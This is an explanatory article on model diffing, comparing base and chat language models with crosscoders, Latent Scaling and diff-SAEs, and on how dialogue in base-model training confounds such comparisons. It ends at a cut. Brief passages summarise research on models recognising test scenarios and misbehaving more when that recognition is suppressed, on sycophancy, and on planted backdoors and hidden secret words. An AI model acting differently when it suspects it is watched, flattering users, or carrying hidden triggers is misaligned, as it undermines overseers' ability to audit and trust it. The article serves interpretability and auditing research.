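# Comparing base and chat models when the base model has already been trained on dialogue

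## What a base-versus-chat comparison is and where dialogue data enters

A large language model usually exists in two versions. The base model continues text, such as by producing a plausible second half of a document when given the first. The chat model, which the developer makes by training the base model further, answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, compare the two versions to learn what the further training changed. They call this work model diffing, after the "diff" that programmers use to list the lines that differ between two versions of a file.

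The comparison depends on what the base model has already learned. Many developers now include conversations between users and assistants in their base models' training data, so the base model may already contain some of what researchers expect to find only in the chat model.

### How training proceeds

Developers train a model in stages and save copies of its parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of web pages, books, papers and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for the model family of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers published every stage.

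Mid-training comes next. The developer keeps the same next-token objective but switches to a much smaller selection of data, usually while lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Olmo 3's mid-training took 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total. The data at this stage tends to favor mathematics, code and question answering. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the specialized part of this data as a warm-up for the tasks that follow. The term "mid-training" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, according to *OctoThinker* (2025). Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, found no standard definition and defined it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and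 longer than post-training. Some developers, including the Olmo team, add another stage for long documents.

Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, typically in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate base models, notes that only the response counts toward the training loss, so the model learns to write replies and not users' messages. Plain next-token training on the same conversation would normally include the user's messages in the loss too. Preference optimization then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred kind more likely. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training reinforces those that score well. The score may come from a program that checks whether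 a mathematical answer is correct.

A released "base" model is normally the last checkpoint before post-training. Olmo 3 Base has been through mid-training and the long-document stage, and Microsoft AI (2026) describes pretraining and mid-training together as producing the base model behind its MAI-Thinking-1. Researchers can infer from the "base" label which stages the developer has not yet run, but not what was in the data.

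### Activations, directions and latents

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Most comparisons look at the residual stream, the running list that every layer reads from and adds its result to. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in several published comparisons, this list has 2,304 entries.

A single entry rarely means much by itself. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across all the entries that becomes stronger when the concept is more present. They also assume superposition, in which the model represents many more concepts than it has entries by letting their directions overlap. This can work because only a few concepts matter at any given token. Both are hypotheses, though much interpretability work depends on them.

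A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to undo the overlap. It takes the activations at one token and rebuilds them as a sum of a few directions, perhaps 100, from a dictionary of many thousands. It is trained to rebuild the original closely while using few entries. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. To find out which concept, they look at the texts on which the latent is most active.

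In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a latent in Gemma 2 2B whose activation reached about 48 on the sentence "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" but stayed at zero when Paris replaced Texas. They concluded that the latent detects false statements by the user. Another latent responded to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation was 57 on "When were you scared?" and only 16 on "When are people scared?"

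Both latents came from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once that gives each latent a separate direction in each model. A latent counts as "chat-only" when its direction in the base model has a length near zero. Both latents met this criterion, and the natural reading is that Gemma learned to represent users' mistakes and their questions about the model during chat tuning.

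### Template tokens

Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format. Special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends, and a role name after the opening marker shows whether the user or the model is speaking. These template tokens matter to the comparison because 40% of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found are active mainly on them.

Base models often cannot handle chat-format tokens. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, produced gibberish when prompted in chat format, and takes this as a sign that the format comes from post-training. That may be right, but a base model that fails this way may still have been trained on conversations.

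Olmo 3's developers tested conversation data for mid-training with and without the special tokens that mark messages in the chat model. With the tokens, the base model kept producing them in its own output, and its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, fell from 49.43 to zero, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the tokens, the score was 46.02. The team removed the template and separated the messages with blank lines, so Olmo 3 Base was trained on conversations without the special tokens. When a chat model is compared with a base model trained this way, some latents that look new may be new only because the base model was not trained on those tokens.

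### Why researchers compare checkpoints

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Just as engineers review a software update by reading what changed since the last version, an auditor might review a new model by examining how it differs from one already in use.

Comparing base and chat models is appealing partly because fine-tuning has traditionally used far less computation than pretraining, so its effects should be fewer and easier to understand than the whole model. Several worrying behaviors also seem to arise or grow during fine-tuning, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) ask whether diffing could have caught a notoriously sycophantic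 model update before OpenAI released it, and answer "maybe". They add that base models probably show such behaviors too, and that fine-tuning likely changes how often the behaviors appear and what triggers them.

At least one developer has used the method in an audit before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares snapshots from different points in training and reports that the model's internal recognition of test scenarios grew stronger. A latent labeled "fake or suspicious content" became more active on prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, and when the auditors suppressed it, the model behaved unethically more often. This result is useful even if both snapshots already contained the concept, because the auditors were measuring how much the representation had grown and did not need to establish where it first came from.

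The premise that fine-tuning is a small change has weakened. *The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026), a talk by the pretraining lead at the AI company Arcee, gives the example of Xiaomi's MiMo team, which reportedly splits its computing budget about equally between pretraining and post-training. The difference between the base and chat versions of such a model could be very large.

Researchers also compare checkpoints to find out where a behavior came from, with mixed results so far. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version. The ten strongest early heads in the chat version had more than twice the effect of the same heads in the base model (0.116 against 0.051), so post-training seems to have amplified an existing effect. But *The Development of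 Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) finds that the base model poorly predicts which questions a chat model will give in to the user on, while the chat model's own checkpoint after preference optimization predicts this much better. Both findings can hold, because a mechanism can exist before post-training even if post-training largely determines when it operates.

### The problem with the subtraction

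In a base-versus-chat comparison, researchers take what they find in the chat model, remove what they also find in the base model, and attribute the rest to post-training. This method can attribute a concept to chat tuning only if the base model lacked it. Suppose that mid-training included a million conversations in which an assistant corrects users' mistakes, and that the base model formed a "false statement" latent from them. The latent would then appear in both models, and researchers would classify it as shared. That classification would correctly describe the two checkpoints, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the concept came from ordinary human text, or that training on assistant dialogue had nothing to do with it.

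Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* identifies a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its assistant character, and finds very similar directions in base models and their post-trained counterparts. In the base models, the direction was associated with human archetypes such as therapists, consultants and coaches, and Anthropic suggests that the assistant character may inherit some of their traits. That is plausible, but a base model trained on assistant dialogue might show the same similarity simply because it had learned the character from that dialogue. We can't distinguish between the two explanations from the similarity alone.

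In the first crosscoder comparison, Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary of one million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found between four and five thousand specific to each. Some of the latents specific to the base model represented exchanges between a human and an assistant that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, so the base model already had some representation of chatbot conversations. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later suggested in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a base model might have a latent for an assistant refusing a request, which fine-tuning then adjusts. If the adjustment is large enough, one concept could show up as two latents, each apparently exclusive to one model.

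### Dialogue, instructions and reasoning traces

The "post-training data" that a base model has seen can be of several kinds, which could teach it quite different things. Dialogue data contains a user's turn followed by an assistant's reply, sometimes over many turns. Single-task instruction data pairs a task with its answer, such as a film review and the question "Is this positive or negative?" followed by a one-word label. Reasoning traces are long worked solutions, often with false starts and checks, and need not involve a user. A base model may have trained on any of these without the others. Olmo 3's mid-training mix has all three, including conversations from an earlier post-training dataset, Tülu 3, and single tasks from the Flan collection.

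The base model's training data affects what a comparison can miss. A model trained only on film reviews and labels would be unlikely to learn latents for an assistant declining a request, or for a user asking the assistant whether it gets scared. Those latents probably depend on dialogue, and a latent for backtracking in a proof probably depends on reasoning traces. This is an inference from what the data contains, and it needs testing.

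The presence of such data does not guarantee a large effect. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which a small share of instruction data, around 1% of training samples, significantly reduced the amount of instruction tuning needed later. Liu and colleagues found almost no effect in a controlled experiment. They mid-trained a one-billion-parameter model on a mix with 5% Flan, then fine-tuned it on LIMA, a small set of prompts and careful responses, and the final loss improved by 0.001. A mix with 20% general-knowledge and dialogue data improved it by 0.002. Their model was small and loss is a coarse measure, so new latents could have formed without changing it much. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every shared concept came from mid-training just because the data made that possible.

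Dialogue data can also enter before mid-training. Singh points to Nemotron 3 Ultra, an NVIDIA model whose pretraining recipe includes three categories of data with "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) in their names, and argues that the names of training stages are less informative than they used to be. Some dialogue enters by accident because people post chatbot conversations online and web crawls collect them. Dumas and colleagues found what looks like a trace of this when they replaced the layers of Gemma's base model one by one with layers from the chat model. Early in the process, the hybrid answered "Who trained you?" with ChatGPT by OpenAI. They presume that the base model had learned the association from its training data.

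Some developers try to keep AI-generated text out of pretraining data. Microsoft AI used no synthetic data from language models in pretraining MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove AI-generated text from the sources it collected. For many other models, outsiders can't tell whether the pretraining data includes such text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a relatively clean example of a base model, and warns that for more recent ones such as Llama and Mistral, nobody can rule out training on the output of other language models.

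## Scoring which concepts are specific to the chat model

Researchers run both models on the same text, record the activations, and score each concept by how strongly it appears in each model. The scores don't directly account for what the base model was trained on. Most published scores come from a crosscoder or from a method meant to fix one of its faults.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024, in a research update they called preliminary. They first applied them within a single model. A concept often persists through many layers, and separate sparse autoencoders find it again in each one. A crosscoder reads all the layers together and can represent the concept with a single latent. It can also read one layer from each of two models, which is the form researchers use for model diffing.

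The inputs are the activations that the same text produces at the same layer of the base and chat models, written $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. An encoder reads both and computes one activation for each latent $j$:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

Training sets the vectors $e_j$ and the constant $b_j$, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Because there is only one $f_j$, a latent is either active for both models or inactive for both. Two decoders then rebuild the activations, one for each model:

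$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}} \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

The vectors $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ are the latent's directions in the two models. They can point different ways and have different lengths. If a latent doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations, training can shrink $d_j^{\text{base}}$ to zero.

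Training minimizes the following loss:

$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty on every active latent, proportional to its activation and to the combined length of its directions. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without some kind of penalty, the crosscoder could use thousands of latents for every token, and there would be little reason to expect any of them to match a concept.

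The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two directions because the sum pushes short directions all the way to zero. Suppose that a latent's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1. Dropping the base direction lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, which is often worth a slightly worse reconstruction. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long vector and used its length, dropping the base direction would lower it only from about 1.005 to 1. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that exclusive latents don't emerge with that penalty.

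### The relative norm difference

The lengths of the two directions give a simple score, the relative norm difference, which Minder and colleagues write as:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

The score is 1 when the base direction has zero length, 0 when the chat direction does, and 0.5 when the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if it scores from 0.9 to 1.0, base-only from 0 to 0.1, and shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and they leave the rest unlabeled. At a score of exactly 0.9, the base direction is still a fifth as long as the chat direction, so a chat-only latent can still be weakly present in the base model. For shared latents, the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one.

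These cut-offs are conventions, and other papers use different ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the length in one model by the sum of both lengths. On that scale, a cut-off of 0.9 becomes about 0.83. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the same fraction but sets the boundaries by fitting a statistical model to the scores of all the latents, so a latent's label depends partly on the other latents in its dictionary. Counts of chat-only latents from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

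Lindsey and colleagues scored the latents in their Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder by direction length and found three obvious groups. This seemed to confirm that the method had found a real division, but most of the model-specific latents had no meaning that the researchers could readily see. For a few thousand of the shared latents, the two directions were barely correlated or even opposed. They suspected that the chat model was using an old concept in a new way, which a score based on length can't detect.

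### Shared concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when both models have it.

One error, called Complete Shrinkage, can occur when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Keeping a short base direction improves the base reconstruction a little, but deleting it reduces the penalty. If deleting it lowers the penalty by more than it worsens the reconstruction, training sets the base direction to zero. The latent then gets a perfect chat-only score, even though the concept is still in the base model's activations and is now part of the reconstruction error.

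The other is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents. Suppose a concept has an activation of 10 and a direction of length 1 in each model. A single shared latent has a penalty of 10 × (1 + 1) = 20. The crosscoder could instead use one latent with only a chat direction and another with only a base direction. Their penalties, 10 × (0 + 1) and 10 × (1 + 0), also add up to 20, and the reconstruction is identical. Because the loss is the same either way, a concept that both models share can appear as one chat-only latent and one base-only latent.

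This is most likely when the two models use a concept in overlapping but different contexts. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn three latents, one shared for the overlap and one exclusive to each model for its own contexts. But two exclusive latents give the same loss and use one fewer dictionary entry.

Minder and colleagues found evidence of such splitting in their L1 crosscoder. In 109 pairs, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means identical directions). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mostly in different contexts. Some of these cases may reflect a real change, since the chat model could have learned to use an old concept in new contexts, but the concept itself would not be new.

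### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to detect both problems. It measures how much of a latent is present in each model's activations without relying on the crosscoder's base direction.

The method takes a latent's chat direction $d$ and its activation $f_i$ on each of many tokens. It then finds the number β for which $\beta f_i d$ comes closest to the base model's actual activations $y_i$, by minimizing the sum of squared errors:

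$$\sum_i \|\beta f_i d - y_i\|^2 = \beta^2 \|d\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2 \; - \; 2\beta \sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i) \; + \; \sum_i \|y_i\|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the solution:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\|d\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

β is large if the base model's activations point along $d$ on the tokens where the latent is active, and near zero if they don't. The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives a second β. The Latent Scaling ratio is the first divided by the second:

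$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models.

Intermediate ratios are ambiguous, as a simplified case shows. If a latent is either on or off, and a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β equals that strength multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.3 could therefore mean that the base model has the concept at full strength on 30% of those tokens, or at 30% strength on all of them. These would be different findings about what chat tuning did.

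The formula has two other limits. Directions overlap because of superposition, so even a new concept can have a small positive β in the base model. The formula also uses only the chat model's direction. If the base model represented the same concept along a different direction, the ratio would be low and the formula would wrongly score the latent as chat-specific. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly note that an exclusive latent in their method shows that one model has a particular representation, not that the other model lacks the concept.

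To find out which fault affects a latent, Minder and colleagues compute two more versions of the ratio:

- The error ratio replaces $y_i$ with what remains of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high if Complete Shrinkage has left the concept in the base model's reconstruction error.
- The reconstruction ratio replaces $y_i$ with the crosscoder's own reconstruction of each model. It is high if other latents already supply the concept to the base model, as in Latent Decoupling.

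A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. For calibration, both ratios were also computed for a sample of shared latents, which should score high.

### Why BatchTopK helps

Both faults come from the L1 penalty, so Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder that instead uses BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK multiplies each latent activation by the combined length of that latent's directions, keeps the $n \times k$ activations with the largest products, and sets the rest to zero. With $k$ at 100, an average of 100 latents are active per token.

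The loss no longer penalizes length, so nothing pushes a short but useful base direction to zero. Splitting a concept also now has a disadvantage, because when both models use the concept, a split pair takes two of the available places instead of the one a shared latent would take.

### The results for Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chat conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and the BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134.

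Latent Scaling showed that most of the 3,176 were not what they seemed. About two-thirds had a ratio above 0.6, compared with one of the 134. The researchers repeated the experiment on four other pairs of models, and the L1 crosscoder was unreliable every time:

| Reference model | Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: share that were false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: share that were false |
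|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Its chat version | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its chat version | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Its chat version | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none found |
| Gemma 2 2B chat | Meditron3-Gemma2-2B | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none found |

BatchTopK still finds more latents specific to the chat model than L1 does, despite the drop from 3,176 to 134 in the chat-only band. For a fair comparison, Minder and colleagues tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference alongside the L1 latents. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold, and 301 of them had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. The chat-only band is reliable for this crosscoder but strict. Only 134 BatchTopK latents score above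 0.9 on the relative norm difference, so at least 167 latents that are strongly specific to the chat model must fall outside the band.

Many of the 134 latents have clear meanings. One is active on "How to build a bomb?" and has an activation of zero on a hostile remark about French people. Another shows the reverse pattern and seems to detect stereotypes. A third relates to the limits of the model's knowledge. It is inactive on "What determines the current Gold price?" but reaches an activation of 52 on "What is the current Gold price?", which the model can't look up. Others respond to jokes, requests for a summary, or the answer length the user wants.

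At least some of these latents affect what the model does. When the researchers added the harmful-instructions direction to the chat model's activations on the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the model said it could not provide instructions and cited safety precautions. Adding the stereotype direction instead produced a warning about harmful generalizations. In both cases, the model went on to discuss cheese-making.

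The ratios for individual latents are less clear-cut than the labels. The latent for questions about the model's own experiences, one of the most intuitive examples of what chat tuning would add, has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43. This is among the highest of the 134 and not far below the cut-off of 0.5. The latent that detects false statements by the user has a ratio of 0.33, while one that becomes active after the model has refused a request has a ratio of only 0.06. The base model's activations therefore appear to contain something along the first two directions. This could be an accidental overlap with other concepts or an earlier, weaker form of the same ones, and the ratio can't distinguish between the two.

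### Testing whether the latents matter

A latent could be specific to the chat model and have no influence on its answers. To test for influence, Minder and colleagues used a form of patching, in which they replaced the chat model's activations at layer 13 partway through its computation. They started with the base model's activations on the same text and added the contributions of a chosen set of latents $S$:

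$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The remaining layers of the chat model then processed the result. The researchers used the KL divergence to measure how far the hybrid's probability distribution over the next token was from the unmodified chat model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If adding a set of latents lowers it, those latents carry some of what makes the chat model behave differently from the base model.

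On 512 conversations, adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over tokens 2 through 10 (the test skips the first token of each response). The two crosscoders did almost equally well. The divergence between the models was more than three times as large on those early tokens as over the whole response, which fits earlier evidence that chat tuning affects the start of an answer most.

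The relative norm difference identified the important latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest scores reduced the early divergence by 50%, while the other half reduced it by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead brought the results close to those of BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found many of the important latents, but the relative norm difference didn't rank them highly.

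The patching test also shows how much the dictionaries leave out. Minder and colleagues added only the reconstruction error, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to represent. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the crosscoder's reconstruction did. On the early tokens, it closed less than half as much. A list of chat-specific latents may therefore describe fairly well how a chat model begins its answer, but it omits much of what happens later in the response. A concept's absence from the list is only weak evidence that chat tuning didn't add it.

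### The bias toward shared latents

BatchTopK fixes an error that produced too many chat-only latents, but all crosscoders are also biased toward finding too few, because a shared latent helps reconstruct two models and an exclusive latent helps with only one. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. BatchTopK will select it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model, even though the exclusive latent matters more to that model.

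They tried to remove this bias toward shared latents by letting each model choose its own top latents. The number of chat-only latents rose, but so did Latent Decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not increase. The bias seems to help protect BatchTopK from false positives.

The bias also affects how often exclusive latents are active and how easy they are to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy model with artificial activations, so they knew the true number of shared and exclusive concepts. Both kinds of latent were active about equally often when the dictionary had plenty of room, but exclusive latents were active more often when space was tight. The researchers think that an exclusive latent gets a place in a crowded dictionary only by covering several concepts at once, which makes it hard to interpret. They think space is also tight when comparing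 real models, since even their largest dictionaries are far too small to hold every concept. In their comparisons of Claude models, exclusive latents were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones.

A new concept that is rare or subtle may therefore get no latent of its own. This matters for chat tuning because some of the behaviors auditors most want to find could be rare.

### Alternatives to the standard crosscoder

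Instead of training a joint dictionary, Dumas and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the chat model alone and then used Latent Scaling to find which of its latents were missing from the base model. This avoids competition between shared and exclusive latents. The chat-specific latents were easy to interpret and were active no more often than the others. But this approach has trouble with old concepts that the chat model uses in new contexts. A crosscoder can give the new contexts a separate latent, whereas a chat-model SAE will probably use one latent for both old and new uses, which makes the latent look shared. The SAE also can't find concepts that the chat model has lost, because it is trained only on the chat model.

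Dumas and colleagues also tried the reverse approach, using an SAE trained on the base model, but the latents it marked as chat-specific had no clear meaning. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that the two models differ too much, or that the base SAE was too small or had too little training.

A more direct method is the diff-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model's activations minus the base model's, so anything that is the same in both cancels out before training. In the patching test, Dumas and colleagues' diff-SAE recovered 88% of the KL gap between the two models, against 60% for the crosscoder. The diff-SAE's reconstruction error recovered only 30%, while the crosscoder's error recovered as much as its reconstruction. A smaller diff-SAE with just 2,304 latents still recovered 82%.

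Other experiments suggest the same thing. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a diff-SAE on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and looked for the latents most responsible for individual disagreements between the models. One of these latents suppressed the words "or concerns". In a hybrid of the two models, 42% of replies to a greeting continued with those words, and adding the latent cut the share to 2%. Chat tuning can thus suppress phrases as well as add concepts, and someone looking for the topics that activate each latent might overlook one like this. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a hidden behavior in a small model and found that a diff-SAE isolated it far better than an L1 crosscoder did. However, the crosscoder was trained on only 250,000 tokens, so the experiment was probably not a fair test of crosscoders.

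The subtraction loses some information. A concept whose strength rises from 4 in the base model to 10 in the chat model leaves the same difference as one that rises from 0 to 6. A diff-SAE can thus show that something changed, but researchers need Latent Scaling or a similar test to tell whether the concept is new or only stronger. It also doesn't capture the many concepts that stayed the same, which a crosscoder lists as shared.

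A third family of methods keeps the crosscoder but changes how it allocates capacity. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and reduced the sparsity penalty on them, so that these latents could capture much of what the models had in common. Most of the latents that remained exclusive to one model then had a single clear meaning, and many related to tool use and chatbot behavior.

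Jiralerspong and Bricken went further with dedicated-feature crosscoders, which reserve part of the dictionary for each model. A latent reserved for one model has no direction in the other, so it can't become shared during training. On artificial data with 102 exclusive concepts among 2,048, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts placed in a reserved section. They argue that this is a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. It's a worse tradeoff when the aim is to establish what post-training added, because mistaking a shared concept for one exclusive to the chat model credits post-training with something the base model already had.

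Researchers also choose the size of the reserved section. If they reserve 5% of the dictionary for the chat model, up to 5% of the latents will be exclusive whether or not chat tuning added that many concepts, so the number of exclusive latents doesn't measure how much changed. Results also vary between runs. In three runs comparing Llama and Qwen chat models from different random starting points, a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen's section every time, but one for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama's section only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that in preliminary experiments their method could work poorly on base and fine-tuned versions of the same model, the comparison needed here. They found "mirror features", exclusive latents in one model that closely resemble exclusive latents in the other.

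*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) applied the design to such a pair, a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning to use tools. On a plot of the latents' directions, the latents in the reserved sections formed separate clusters, while a standard crosscoder's exclusive and shared latents were mixed together. But 36 dedicated-feature crosscoders did not differ significantly from 12 standard ones in how much their reconstructions changed the base model's tool use (p = 0.12). The separation on the plot may come more from the crosscoder's design than from differences between the models.

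*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) combines reserved space with the idea behind the diff-SAE. It sets aside 80% of the dictionary for latents that need not be shared, and adds a loss term that makes these latents alone predict the difference between the two models' activations. It also trains on replies written by each model, which brings out differences that ordinary text might not show. Across ten models with narrow fine-tuning, such as one trained to believe false facts and another trained to hide a secret word, it reliably found latents that controlled the new behavior. Kassem and colleagues examined only the three most exclusive latents for each model. That may be enough when fine-tuning changes one thing, but chat tuning changes far more, and how well the method works there is an open question.

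### What the scores are relative to

All of these methods need a second model to compare against. The relative norm difference uses the length of a direction in that model, Latent Scaling puts that model's activations in the numerator, and a diff-SAE subtracts them. None of the formulas measures when or how either model learned a concept. Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish concepts learned during chat tuning from existing ones that became active in new places, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claims about where their exclusive latents came from.

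The Gemma experiments hint that the choice of reference checkpoint can matter a lot. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B had 134 exclusive latents in a BatchTopK crosscoder when compared with its base model. When Minder and colleagues used that chat version as the reference for Meditron, a medical model built from it, Meditron had none. Meditron presumably still has most of Gemma's chat concepts, but the reference has them too, so they aren't exclusive to Meditron. The two results aren't a controlled comparison, because medical fine-tuning is also narrower than chat tuning and would probably add fewer concepts from any starting point.

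The choice of base model can change the score, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a latent for users' false statements has a β of 10 in the chat model, 7 in a released base model that has trained on dialogue, and 1 in a checkpoint saved before the developer added the dialogue. The latent looks largely shared when the chat model is compared with the released base model (ν = 0.7), but almost entirely new when it is compared with the earlier checkpoint (ν = 0.1).

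## How dialogue in the base model changes the score

Dialogue in the base model's training data can raise or lower the scores. A concept that the base model learned from assistant dialogue looks shared, which lowers the count of new concepts. But if the base model saw dialogue in a different format from the chat model, a concept it already had can look new. How much these errors matter depends on what researchers mean by "what chat tuning added".

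### Three meanings of "what chat tuning added"

The phrase can refer to three quantities, which come apart once a base model has trained on dialogue:

- The run effect is the change that the developer's post-training run made to the released base model.
- The total dialogue effect is the change due to all the dialogue data, whether the developer used it before or during post-training.
- The fresh-start effect is the change that the same post-training run would have made to a model that had never trained on dialogue.

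Let $P$ be a concept's strength before the model trained on dialogue, $B$ its strength in the released base model, and $C$ its strength in the chat model. Let $C^*$ be its strength in a hypothetical chat model, the one the developer would get by post-training the dialogue-free model. Then:

$$\text{run effect} = C - B \qquad \text{total dialogue effect} = C - P \qquad \text{fresh-start effect} = C^* - P$$

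A base-versus-chat comparison uses only $B$ and $C$, so it measures the run effect. It understates the total dialogue effect by $B - P$, the strength the concept gained from dialogue before post-training began.

The measured run effect will often understate the fresh-start effect too, but this depends on the post-training data. If that data contains enough examples to teach the concept from scratch, $C^*$ is close to $C$, and the fresh-start effect is about as large as the total dialogue effect. This seems likely for concepts like refusal, which post-training usually covers heavily. But post-training examples may instead build on what mid-training taught. Suppose a concept rises from 0.6 to 1.0 in post-training, but would have risen only from 0 to 0.2 without the earlier dialogue. The measured run effect of 0.4 then overstates the fresh-start effect of 0.2.

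Finding $C^*$ requires actually doing the training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) comes close to the right design. It applies reinforcement learning with random rewards to checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, and holds the training conditions, architecture and number of parameters fixed. Some checkpoints come from pretraining, which ended at 3,896 billion tokens, and others from 5 to 50 billion tokens into mid-training. However, the study compares gains on tasks such as grade-school mathematics and code, and these gains don't show which concepts each model acquired.

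Mid-training can also teach something that post-training then removes. Gemma's base model seems to have associated chatbots with ChatGPT, while the finished chat model correctly names Google. If such an association had a strength of 0 before any dialogue, 0.6 in the base model and 0.1 in the chat model, the run effect would be −0.5 and the total dialogue effect +0.1. The usual comparison would then give the wrong sign for the total dialogue effect.

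### When the run effect is enough

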